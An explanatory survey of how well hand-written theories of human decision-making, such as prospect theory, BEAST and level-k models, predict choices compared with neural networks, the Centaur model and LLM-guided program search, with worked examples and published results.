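Suppose option A pays 5 for sure, and option B pays 60 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The simplest theory is that people choose by expected value, the average payoff. B's expected value is 0.1 × 60 = 6, so the theory predicts that people choose B over A.

Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its subjective value, or utility. Utility usually grows more slowly than money, so 60 is worth less than twelve times as much as 5. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) fitted a version of prospect theory in which the utility of a gain x is x^0.91. Then A is worth 5^0.91, or 4.33, and B is worth 0.1 × 60^0.91, or 4.15, so A is now slightly better.

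Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, also replaces each probability with a subjective weight. In the fitted version the weight is

w(p) = 0.83p^0.84 / (0.83p^0.84 + (1 − p)^0.84)

A probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.116, which raises B's value to 4.81, again higher than A's. In this fit, losses also count 1.14 times as much as gains of the same size. If B carried a loss of 2 instead of a payoff of 0, its value would fall to 3.01, well below A's.

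People given the same choice don't all choose alike, so the theory needs one more step to turn values into probabilities:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25 × (value of B − value of A)))

For the original choice, this formula gives B a 53 percent share under prospect theory, 49 percent under expected utility and 56 percent under expected value. The whole prospect theory model takes a few lines of code and five fitted numbers, and a reader can check what each number does.

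### Letting a network choose the curves

If prospect theory predicts badly, its structure could be wrong, or only the particular curves chosen for it. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) separated these two possibilities in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They kept the 9,831 problems in choices13k that had feedback and no hidden probabilities, trained models on about 9,000 of them, and tested the models on the rest. They repeated this 50 times with different splits.

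For expected utility, they trained a small network that takes a payoff and returns its utility. The rest of the calculation is fixed. It multiplies each utility by its probability, adds the results, and compares the two gambles. Training can bend the utility curve into almost any shape, but it can't make the utility of a payoff of 60 depend on how likely that payoff is or on what else is on offer. If training works well, the remaining error comes from the structure of expected utility theory, not from a poor choice of curve.

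The next model also learns the weighting curve for probabilities, which makes it the most flexible form of prospect theory. A third, called value-based, doesn't have to multiply utilities by weights. Its network takes all of a gamble's payoffs and probabilities and returns a single value. But it still values each gamble separately, so if most people prefer A to B and B to C, it must predict that most prefer A to C. The last model, called context-dependent, removes this constraint by using an ordinary neural network that takes both gambles together and returns a choice probability.

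Relaxing expected utility to prospect theory reduced the mean squared error, relaxing prospect theory to the value-based model reduced it by more, and letting the network see both gambles at once reduced it by the most. The table shows how often four of the models predicted the more popular gamble. The last column gives completeness, calculated from these percentages with guessing as the baseline and the unrestricted network as the best achievable.

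| Model | What training can change | More popular gamble predicted | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | utility curve | 81.4% | 90% |
| Prospect theory | utility and weighting curves | 82.3% | 93% |
| Mixture of theories | two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.2% | 98% |
| Unrestricted network | everything | 84.8% | 100% |

Percentages like these understate the differences between the theories, because a prediction of 51 percent counts as fully correct when the real share is 95 percent. Still, a theory with two curves achieved most of the network's predictive accuracy.

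The trained utility curve flattened as payoffs grew and differed between gains and losses, much as economists had proposed. The trained weighting curve overweighted low and medium probabilities, though by much less than in most earlier uses of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues tested 21 other published theories on the same data, and none did better than prospect theory.

### What the other gamble changes

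Valuing each gamble separately caused the largest loss, so the researchers looked for the part of that constraint that mattered. They returned to multiplying utilities by weights and let the curves depend on progressively more information. Predictions barely improved when a payoff's utility could depend on the other payoffs in its own gamble, but improved markedly when it could also depend on the payoffs in the other gamble. Letting the weights depend on the probabilities in both gambles added only a little. Multiplying utilities by weights was therefore not a serious restriction, as long as a payoff's utility could vary with the other gamble.

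They then used this finding to write a more readable theory, the mixture of theories in the table. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that overweights small ones. Two networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend the curves. If every payoff of one gamble is better than every payoff of the other, the theory uses neither the curves nor the networks and predicts a fixed error rate.

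This theory predicted choices on new problems about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. It also predicted individual participants' choices better than prospect theory did, with a mean squared error of 0.058 compared with 0.063.

A reader can plot and understand the four curves, but not the networks that choose between them. When the researchers summarized those choices afterward, they found that the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility curve the theory would use, and that the smallest payoff and the number of losses best predicted the weighting curve. This summary describes the networks' behavior only roughly. To put the whole theory in the restricted format, somebody would have to replace the networks with a written rule and measure how much accuracy is lost.

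### When there is less data

The ranking depends on how many problems the models are trained on. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300 problems, and with that much data, human-written theories generally did better than the networks. The learned utility curve needed about a quarter of the training data to beat the classic curves, and the learned prospect theory needed about a fifth.

Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version, applies the weights to payoffs in order of size. This constraint prevents it from ranking a clearly worse gamble above a better one. The cumulative version did better than the original with a few hundred problems but slightly worse with thousands, so a psychologist working with the older, smaller datasets would have had good reason to prefer it.

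An unrestricted network can predict very badly when it has little data. In a 2015 prediction competition with 90 training problems, a standard network that received only the payoffs and probabilities had an error of 0.074, according to Bourgin and colleagues. BEAST, a theory that psychologists had written by hand, had an error of 0.0099. The researchers then trained a network on BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 invented problems before adjusting it to the human data. This network had an error of 0.0053, lower than either method alone.

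On choices13k, the benefit of starting from BEAST shrank as the data grew. With 1 percent of the training data, or about 100 problems, the error was 0.016 for a network that started from BEAST and 0.039 for one that did not. With all the data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. Starting from the theory greatly reduced the data needed, but with enough data the network could learn the same things from people's choices. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes a similar use of BEAST, with 20,000 artificial choices as extra training for models that predict choices between gambles described in words. In all these cases the theory ends up in a network's weights, where nobody can read it.

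### A theory that samples

BEAST stands for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. It is close to a probabilistic program in the literal sense, because it makes random draws to reach a choice. It starts with the difference between the gambles' expected values, adds the result of a small number of imagined outcomes, and adds some noise. The imagined outcomes can come from four sources, which favor different options in the earlier choice between 5 for sure and a 10 percent chance of 60:

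- Draws from the true probabilities favor A nine times out of ten, because B usually pays nothing.
- Draws that treat every possible payoff as equally likely favor B, which then pays 30 on average.
- Draws that consider only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss favor A, which always gives a gain.
- Draws that assume the worst favor A, because B's worst payoff is nothing.

In 2018, Plonsky and colleagues ran a competition in which models trained on 210 problems predicted choices in 60 new ones. The winner, BEAST-GB, combines BEAST with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees take as input a description of the gambles, BEAST's prediction, and features based on psychological ideas, such as how much more often one gamble pays better than the other.

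BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0057, and the runner-up, a slightly modified BEAST with no machine learning, had 0.0059. That difference could easily be due to chance. Only one of the 20 submissions used no behavioral theory, and it came 16th. With 210 training problems, then, keeping to a written theory added almost nothing to the error.

### Combining the theory with machine learning

Plonsky and colleagues later expanded their study to include choices13k. On the problems Peterson and colleagues had used, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.00842, a quarter lower than the unrestricted network's 0.0113. Peterson and colleagues had treated that network as an estimate of the best possible performance.

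This changes the completeness scores too. Plonsky and colleagues estimated the error of a perfect theory from how much people disagreed when they faced the same problem, rather than using a network as the standard. By their measure, the unrestricted network was only about 88 percent complete. The table's 93 percent for prospect theory is therefore too high, because it was calculated as if the network were perfect.

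The original version of BEAST, with constants fitted to 90 problems from the 2015 competition, had a completeness of only 66 percent on choices13k. A variant fitted to choices13k reached 88.3 percent, about the same as the unrestricted network. Most of BEAST's apparent disadvantage had come from its old constants, not from its format. Refitting the original takes considerable work because it must simulate random draws for each prediction, so a comparison can easily leave a written theory with constants that don't suit the data.

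The researchers also tested BEAST-GB with some features removed. It did about as well without BEAST's prediction, but its error rose to 0.00877 without the psychological features and to 0.00915 without either. So even with nearly 9,000 training problems, the trees could not learn everything that the psychologists had put into the features. Yet the version without either still beat the unrestricted neural network, so the choice of machine-learning method mattered more here than the theory did.

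A third dataset combines 15 experiments in which people chose once between simple gambles, without feedback. It was a harder test because BEAST did badly on it, with a completeness of only 36 percent, mainly because BEAST gives expected value more weight than these participants did. The best of 53 other written theories, a version of cumulative prospect theory, reached 93.8 percent. BEAST-GB reached 94.8 percent, a small but statistically significant lead, even though the written theories had the advantage of being fitted to each participant separately.

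BEAST-GB also did well on experiments it had never seen. When the researchers trained it on 14 of the 15 experiments and tested it on the remaining one, its average completeness was 85 percent. Some problems appeared in more than one experiment, so the researchers could also use people's choices in one experiment to predict choices in another. BEAST-GB's error was 10 percent lower than the error of those predictions, which none of the written theories beat. The published version of the study, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), concludes that behavioral theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful or the theory predicts poorly by itself.

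### Is the combination still a readable theory?

BEAST would count as a theory in the restricted format, but BEAST-GB would count only if the format put no limit on fitted numbers. A patient reader could follow any one of BEAST-GB's trees, but its prediction is the sum of all of them. Plonsky and colleagues call it impractical to analyze how the winning model's trees work.

They suggest using BEAST to explain BEAST-GB. In the competition, the two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.963, so the reasons behind BEAST's prediction will usually explain BEAST-GB's as well. But they don't explain the corrections that the trees make to BEAST. On the 15 experiments, where BEAST was only 36 percent complete, these corrections account for much of the accuracy, and an explanation based on BEAST would often be wrong.

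The combination could still help people write better theories. Wherever BEAST-GB predicts well and BEAST doesn't, there is a regularity that someone could try to write down. The researchers developed the mixture of theories in a similar way, by looking for problems where an unrestricted network did much better than a classic theory.

### Games between two players

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, made the same kind of comparison for games, where the payoff depends on another person's choice. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games. In each game, two players each chose between two options without knowing what the other would do. Each participant played 20 different games against different opponents and got no feedback between games.

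The main theories in this field describe how far ahead people think. Suppose option A pays a player 30 if the opponent chooses C and 2 if the opponent chooses D, while option B pays 10 for C and 14 for D. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent chooses at random, so A is worth 16 on average, B is worth 12, and the player chooses A. A level-2 player assumes that the opponent is a level-1 player. If D has the higher average payoff for the opponent, the level-2 player expects D and chooses B. The full theory adds a number for how noisily people choose, which works like the 0.25 in the formula for gambles, and another for how much they dislike risk.

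The table gives results for some of the models. The researchers calculated completeness with an unrestricted network as the standard.

| Model | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 24% |
| Level 1, with noise and risk aversion | 0.0218 | 82% |
| Level 3, also with beliefs about the opponent's noise | 0.0181 | 86.5% |
| Level 2, with a network setting both kinds of noise | 0.0109 | 96% |
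| Mixed levels, with networks setting the levels and both kinds of noise | 0.0096 | 97% |
| Unrestricted network | 0.0073 | 100% |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. As a prediction of what people do, it had a larger mean squared error than assuming they choose at random. Its completeness of 24 percent reflects only how well its predictions track the differences between games. Calculated from mean squared error, it would be about −94 percent.

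The best theory with fixed numbers was 13.5 points short of the network. The network is a better standard here than it was for gambles, because its error was not much larger than the error from sampling alone. About 39 people played each game, so if 70 percent of people would choose the same option, sampling would produce an error of about 0.005.

As with gambles, most of the loss came from treating every problem alike. In a theory with fixed numbers, people choose just as noisily in an easy game as in a confusing one. Zhu and colleagues closed most of the gap by letting a network set the noise separately for each game. Letting people's own noise vary mattered more than varying their beliefs about their opponents' noise.

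They call the result an interpretable model, and its overall structure is easy to follow. But each of its networks has three layers of 300 units, or about 180,000 fitted numbers, compared with a handful in the original theory. To explain what the networks had learned, the researchers built a complexity index from features of the games. The index rises, for example, when one player can win much more than the other, and falls when one outcome is best for both players and neither would want to leave it.

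In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games with a higher index and felt less sure of their choices, although both correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24. The index accounted for only 33 percent of the variation in the noise that the network assigned to games, and the same approach accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in the beliefs about opponents' noise. Much of the improvement from 86.5 to 96 percent may therefore depend on patterns that nobody has yet written down.

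## A neural model of human choices against hand-written theories: Centaur

Prospect theory doesn't explain how people memorize a list of words or learn which slot machine pays best, so psychologists write separate theories for those tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compared 14 of these task-specific theories with Centaur, a single neural network that predicts choices in any experiment researchers can describe in text. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better in all but one of the experiments compared. Later tests suggest that much of its lead comes from patterns in each person's earlier choices, which a written theory could also use.

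Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. The experiments cover slot-machine games, memory tests, categorization, multi-step planning and gambles, including choices13k. The researchers converted every experiment to text by hand. Each transcript records one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, every choice and any feedback.

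The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. They left those weights unchanged and trained a small addition to each layer. Where a layer multiplies its input X by a table of weights W, the addition changes the result to

XW + αXL₁L₂

Here α is a scaling factor, L₁ is a tall table with eight columns, and L₂ is a wide table with eight rows. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together hold 128,000. In total, the added tables hold about 100 million numbers, or 0.15 percent of Llama's size. Training adjusted these numbers to make the participants' actual choices more probable, and took about five days on one graphics processor.

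### The written models

The 14 hand-written models cover most of the experiments in Psych-101. They include a version of prospect theory, a model that categorizes an object by its similarity to remembered examples, and several models of learning from reward.

One of the learning models describes the two-step task, a game in which the player searches for treasure in space. The player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet with probability 0.7 and to the other ship's usual planet with probability 0.3. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, and the chosen alien may have treasure. Each alien's chance of having treasure drifts slowly during the game.

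Suppose ship 1 makes an unusual trip to ship 2's planet, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats choices that led to treasure will value ship 1 more, while one who plans ahead will value ship 2 more, because it is the better way to reach that planet. The model combines these two strategies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) sets out its equations.

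In an invented example, the best alien is now worth 0.6 on ship 2's planet and 0.4 on ship 1's. Planning gives ship 1 a value of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.46, and ship 2 a value of 0.54. If past rewards alone give the ships values of 0.6 and 0.4, an even mixture gives 0.53 and 0.47, and the player slightly favors ship 1. The model's five fitted numbers set the balance between planning and past rewards, the speed of learning, how far a reward on the planet changes the value of the ship, the tendency to repeat the last choice of ship, and the noise.

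Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters per model to all the participants in the training data, because they wanted to predict the choices of people who were not in that data.

### Predicting new participants

The researchers trained on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. Over about 990,000 choices, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for the hand-written models and 0.58 for Llama before tuning.

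A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of e^(−0.44), or about 0.64, to the choice the participant made. The written models typically gave it about 0.57. (These are geometric averages, and the number of options varies between experiments.) The difference is modest for one choice, but over a session of 100 choices, a gap of 0.12 nats per choice means Centaur gives the whole session a probability about 160,000 times as high as the written models do.

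The comparison includes only experiments for which the researchers had implemented a hand-written model, and it merges studies that used the same task. Bowers and colleagues (2025) put Centaur's record at 159 of 160 experiments in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, but that figure includes experiments that had no hand-written model to compare Centaur with.

### New stories and new machines

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101. One was the two-step task with flying carpets in place of spaceships. Another was a three-armed bandit, a game with three options of unknown value. Psych-101 contains bandit games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

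| Test | Guessing | Written model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | – | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Two-step task with flying carpets | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Three-armed bandit | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning | – | none | 1.92 | 1.65 |

If we treat Centaur as the best achievable predictor and guessing as the baseline, the hand-written model's completeness is 45 percent for the carpets and 17 percent for the three-armed bandit.

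The written models had to make these predictions with parameter values fitted to the most similar experiment in Psych-101, which for the carpets was the spaceship version. Da Pelo and colleagues report a score of 0.588 for the same kind of model fitted to the carpet dataset and tested on held-out participants. Refitting therefore closes only about a fifth of the gap to Centaur and raises completeness to 57 percent.

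For the three-armed bandit, the written model used parameter values fitted to a game with two options, and Binz and colleagues report no refitted score. Refitting might matter much more here, because the written model was hardly better than guessing, while Llama scored 0.62 with no training on Psych-101. Centaur had also been trained on games with more than three options, so the new game fell between games in its training data. The result is good evidence that Centaur transfers well, but weaker evidence that a written theory of the three-armed bandit has to predict badly.

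### No written model for logic

The last test used logic questions based on the Law School Admission Test. Binz and colleagues had deliberately left studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101, but tuning on it still improved the score from 1.92 to 1.65.

This comparison included no hand-written model, because the training data contained no similar problems to fit one to and the researchers saw no clear way to build one that could carry over anything useful. The two-step model, for example, has values for ships and aliens but nothing to represent the premises of an argument. Before a program could assign a probability to any answer, someone would have to write a new theory of how people understand the question and draw conclusions from it.

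The average score of 0.56 doesn't reflect this loss of coverage. Centaur produced a prediction with no new work except putting the experiment into text.

The result shows more clearly that Centaur improved on Llama than that it predicted responses accurately. Standard questions on the admission test have five options, and guessing among five scores 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. Guessing would score worse if some responses had more possible answers, but Binz and colleagues don't report a score for guessing.

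Centaur also can't handle experiments that depend on images or sounds that words don't capture, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this biased their selection of experiments. Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making, and its participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries.

### Getting to know the participant

Centaur predicts each choice from everything the participant has done so far, so its predictions can adjust to one person who is cautious and another who likes to alternate between options. Many hand-written models also use earlier rewards and choices, but with the same parameter values for everyone, they can't adjust to the individual.

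For example, suppose half of all people choose A over B 90 percent of the time, and the other half choose B 90 percent of the time. A theory that uses one fixed probability for everyone scores 0.69 at best, by giving each option a 50 percent chance. A predictor that uses one of a person's earlier choices can give an 82 percent chance that the person will choose the same option again. After a few more choices, it can almost certainly identify which group the person belongs to, and its average score approaches 0.33.

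A probabilistic program can do this as well:

```
prefers_a = sample(Coin(0.5))
for choice in session:
    observe(Coin(0.9 if prefers_a else 0.1), choice)
```

The first line gives each person a hidden preference, and each choice that person makes updates the posterior for it. A theory in the restricted format can therefore be adjusted to individuals. The hand-written models in the comparison lacked this feature because of how the researchers fitted them.

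Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each choice between gambles in choices13k without the participant's other choices. Its predictions were then only about as good as the written model's. The same was true in an experiment on choosing between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. The test puts Centaur at a slight disadvantage, because it was trained on full sessions and had rarely predicted a choice without any history. Still, the results suggest that Centaur's lead in these two experiments came from information about the participant rather than from a better account of the options.

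Better programs than the hand-written models were also available. For gambles, a refitted version of BEAST already predicted the choices in choices13k about as well as an unrestricted neural network. In a different experiment, where people chose between products using expert ratings, Binz and colleagues used Centaur to correct a short formula until it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

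Centaur also benefited from Llama's pretraining. Before tuning, Llama was only 0.02 nats behind the written models, so it had already learned a good deal from text on the internet and elsewhere about how people choose. The preprint of the study, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024), reports a check that found no signs that Llama had memorized the experiments' text, but the check covered each transcript only up to the first human choice. Llama's training data could still have included articles that describe the experiments and their results. Psychologists who write theories have read those articles too, but they have to turn what they know into equations.

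### Taking away the task

If Centaur relies heavily on earlier choices, it may not need information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested it without each kind of information. Centaur beat the hand-written models even without task information, but did worse than those models on some other tasks without the choice history. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from how each choice depends on earlier ones.

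Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks where Centaur predicts people best. In one of these, participants learn which trees grow well in which of two gardens. They see how leafy and branchy a tree is, press one key to plant it or another to reject it, and find out how many points planting it would have earned. Liu and Ding changed the transcripts in three ways:

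- They deleted the instructions but kept the descriptions of trees, choices and points.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text said.
- They deleted everything except the participant's key presses.

Centaur still beat the written models on all four tasks after the first two changes, and on two of the four when it was given only key presses. Liu and Ding argue that a model that understood the instructions would have performed at chance without them and would have answered J when told to. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues.

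Neither of the first two changes is decisive. Without the instructions, a reader could still work out most of the garden game from the descriptions. The transcripts with the order to press J also show people pressing other keys. Centaur is meant to predict those people's choices, and a good predictor should infer that they weren't following the order.

The third change is harder to explain away. On two tasks, Centaur predicted people better from key presses alone than a theory given the whole task did. This counts against the written models as much as against Centaur, because they evidently miss simple habits such as repeating or alternating. A person could add these habits to a program in a line or two. Centaur did use information about the task, though, since it predicted significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones.

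### Prediction and explanation

A model might predict behavior perfectly without explaining it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accept that Centaur predicts behavior well but deny that it leads toward a theory of the mind, because it proposes no mechanism. They point out that a theory has to rule things out. No serious theory of memory allows an event to become easier to recall simply because time has passed. But if a dataset came from people whose memories worked that way, the same training would probably reproduce their behavior just as well.

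That objection applies to the training method more than to the finished model. Centaur does assign low probability to some behavior. In one experiment, participants predicted either another person's moves in simple games or those of an artificial player with matched statistics. Centaur was right 64 percent of the time about people and 35 percent of the time about the artificial player, which human participants had also found harder to predict. But a researcher can learn what Centaur rules out only by thinking of cases and running them, whereas the two-step model's equations show at once that a reward can never make the same alien less attractive.

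Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a machine works like a person because it behaves like one. A plane flies without flapping its wings, so a theory of how birds fly doesn't explain how it flies. They scored Centaur against four requirements taken from theories of how people play the two-step task. Centaur met only the requirement to keep information available between the first choice and the reward. It failed the requirements for gradual learning during the task, explicit planning and a limited memory. This shows that Centaur doesn't implement the standard theory, but not that the theory is right. Centaur predicts people's choices better than the model based on that theory.

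Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur with five language models that had no training on Psych-101. Given a document about the rewards in the two-step task, these models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. They warn that the scores aren't strictly comparable, because they had to estimate each probability from 150 repeated answers. When they removed the current trial's reward from the document, two of the models scored 0.669 and 0.688, almost as badly as guessing. The close match apparently depended on information that participants don't have when choosing. The argument about the ascription fallacy doesn't rely on this experiment, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior.

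In *The New York Times* (2025), Olivia Guest of Radboud University called prediction "a red herring" in this context, and Gary Lupyan of Indiana University said the goal is understanding. Binz agreed that Centaur doesn't yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box," and said he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. The *Nature* paper likewise describes turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step.

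Centaur can serve as a benchmark without explaining how people choose, so for this purpose the tests on choice history matter more than the dispute about explanation. Suppose a theory describes perfectly how people compare two gambles but ignores their habits from one choice to the next. It would look incomplete compared with Centaur, and a researcher might waste months repairing the part that was already right. Giving Centaur and the theory the same information would avoid this.

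### Simulated participants

Some researchers now use Centaur to produce data as well as to judge theories. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a system in which Centaur simulates 25 participants in each new experiment and another language model writes theories to explain their choices. The researchers then test the theories on ten experiments with real people. They used the original Centaur, but newer versions are in development. Binz told The New York Times that his team was expanding the dataset fivefold, and the preprint invites other researchers to contribute to a successor dataset, Psych-201.

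The team wants future data to include participants' age, personality and social background. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) mentions recent versions of Centaur and proposes simulating particular kinds of people, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits.

Simulating a participant is harder than predicting a real participant's next choice. In the tests on new participants, Centaur saw the person's real choices up to that point, so a bad prediction didn't affect later ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) explains that a simulated participant has only its own earlier choices and the resulting feedback to go on. Small errors can therefore accumulate.

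Binz and colleagues tried this with three experiments. In a slot-machine game, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the two-step task, some simulated players planned ahead, some only repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others did both, much like the human players. In the test with the artificial player, Centaur had the same difficulty as people.

Critics soon found experiments in which Centaur did not behave like a person. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, describes complaints that it recalled far more digits than people can and responded with superhuman reaction times. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues ran such tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people. They argue that Binz and colleagues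 never tested Centaur severely enough to expose these failures.

A written theory of memory would normally include a limit on how much a person can hold in mind, and a reader could check for it before running any simulation. With Centaur, researchers have to run experiments to find out whether such a limit is missing. *Toward an automated science of the mind* recommends checking any simulator continually against new human data, so researchers will still need human participants.

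## Searching for programs that explain human choices

A person could add the missing habits to the handwritten theories that Centaur beat, but a language model can propose thousands of such changes, and other software can keep the ones that improve predictions. In one large experiment with people, programs found this way closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between the best handwritten theory and a neural network. But those programs were too long and tangled to understand, and programs that people could easily read were guaranteed to keep only about half of the improvement.

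### Evolving a program

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) describes CogFunSearch, a system that searches for theories of how people and animals learn from reward. Its data come from bandit games in which the payoffs change over time. Each theory is a Python function that runs once per trial. It takes the last choice, the last reward and a few stored numbers, updates those numbers, and returns the probability of choosing each option.

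The search starts from a basic program and repeats four steps:

1. A language model receives some earlier programs with their scores and writes a modified version.
2. Numerical software fits the new program's constants, such as the speed of learning, to half of each participant's sessions.
3. The software scores the program by how probable it makes the choices in the other half, then swaps the halves and does the same again.
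4. The search favors high-scoring programs when it picks the next ones to modify.

Suppose the current program gives people's choices an average probability of 0.50, and the language model adds a line that makes the values of unchosen options fade. If the score rises to 0.52, the search will probably build more programs from the new version. If it falls to 0.49, the search will rarely do so. The software refits the constants for every program, so the language model doesn't have to supply them. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) applies the same two-level search to rock-paper-scissors, starting from a program that plays the Nash equilibrium.

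Castro's team used data from 862 people, 20 rats and 347 fruit flies, and kept half of the participants for testing. For all three species, the discovered programs predicted choices better than the best published theory. They closed most of the gap between that theory and recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory of earlier trials in their hidden units.

The more complex programs tended to predict choices more accurately, although some much simpler ones still beat the published theories. The team chose its final programs mainly for accuracy.

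### Matching a neural network

Several of the same researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, then tried to close the remaining gap. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes DataDIVER, which runs a more powerful search twice, first for accuracy alone and then to simplify the programs found in the first search.

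On five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, the most accurate programs did about as well overall as recurrent networks. They did significantly better on three datasets, including the monkey data. The network did worse there than even the handwritten theory, probably because it had too little data. The programs did significantly worse than the network on the human data, where the average probability they gave to people's choices was 5.8 percentage points higher than the handwritten theory's and 0.9 points lower than the network's. With the handwritten theory as the baseline and the network as the best achievable, the programs' completeness is 5.8/6.7, or 87 percent.

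The network in this comparison was small, with 16 hidden units, and the researchers trained it on everyone's sessions combined, whereas the programs had constants fitted to each person. A larger network with more training data might be a stronger baseline.

To simplify the programs, DataDIVER needs a measure of complexity. It uses Halstead effort, a formula from software engineering that counts the operators in a program (such as + and =) and the operands (the variables and numbers they act on):

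effort = N log₂(n) × (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂)

N is the total number of operators and operands, and n is the number of different ones. Of the different ones, n₁ are operators and n₂ are operands, and N₂ is the total number of operands. Take a standard learning rule, in which the value of an option moves part of the way toward the latest reward:

```
value = value + rate * (reward - value)
```

If the parentheses count as one operator, this line has five different operators and three different operands. Operators appear five times in the line, and so do operands. Its effort is 30 × 2.5 × 5/3, or 125, while the line `value = reward` has an effort of 2.4. The formula ignores names, so a program whose variables are called x1 and x2 would score the same as the same program with helpful names. DataDIVER therefore has a language model rewrite each simplified program for readability, then checks on random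 inputs that its behavior hasn't changed.

Each simplifying search has a floor, which is the minimum share of the improvement over the handwritten theory that the program must keep. The table gives the average effort across all five datasets, relative to the most accurate programs. The last column is only a rough guide because it multiplies the 87 percent by each floor.

| Program | Improvement it must keep | Effort | How readable the researchers found it | Completeness on human data |
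|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | – | 100% | too complex to interpret readily | 87% |
| High floor | 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable | 78% |
| Medium floor | 75% | 14% | understandable with moderate effort | 65% |
| Low floor | 50% | 10% | readily understandable | 43% |

The low-floor programs were simpler than the handwritten theories, averaging 59 percent of their effort, and nearly all of the discovered programs predicted significantly better than those theories. So psychologists can replace their current theories with shorter, more accurate programs. But if the theory has to be easy to read in full, more than half of the gap to the network may remain.

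### Reading a discovered program

In the human experiment, people pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. Most theories of such games use the standard learning rule above. The discovered programs pointed to a different one, which in simplified form is:

```
value[chosen] = reward
average = average + a * (reward - average)
for key in unchosen:
    value[key] = value[key] + b * (average - value[key])
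```

The first line replaces the chosen key's old value with the latest reward, as if the player remembered it. The second line keeps a running average of recent rewards, and the last two lines move the values of the other keys toward that average. The constants a and b are fitted. The player tends to press keys with higher values.

Suppose a player presses the same key twice and gets 80 points, then 30. Under the standard rule, with a starting value of 50 and a rate of one half, the key's value goes to 65 and then 47.5. If the first reward had been 20 instead of 80, the value would have ended at 32.5, so a good reward two presses ago still makes the player more likely to stay. Under the discovered rule, the key's value ends at 30 either way. The earlier 80 raises only the running average, which raises the values of the other three keys and makes the player more likely to switch.

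Kasenberg and colleagues reexamined the data and found that a reward on the latest press made people more likely to repeat it, while rewards from two to ten presses ago made them more likely to switch.

Two of the programs also contained an unusual theory of habit, in which pressing a key repeatedly builds up a tendency to press it again, but a single press of another key can erase that tendency. Standard theories predict that the longer someone has pressed one key, the more likely they are to return to it after trying another. In the data, this was true only for runs of up to five presses. Beyond that, returning became less likely.

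These checks used the experiment that the programs were fitted to, so they show that the programs describe that experiment well, but they don't show that the brain works this way. The researchers call the programs candidate hypotheses and say the real test is a very different kind of experiment.

Reading the code was also not enough to find the rule. At first the researchers thought the programs updated the chosen key's value gradually. They discovered the overwriting only when software deleted lines and simplified operations one at a time and scored the program again after each change. Such tests are easy to run and interpret with a program because each change affects one named step.

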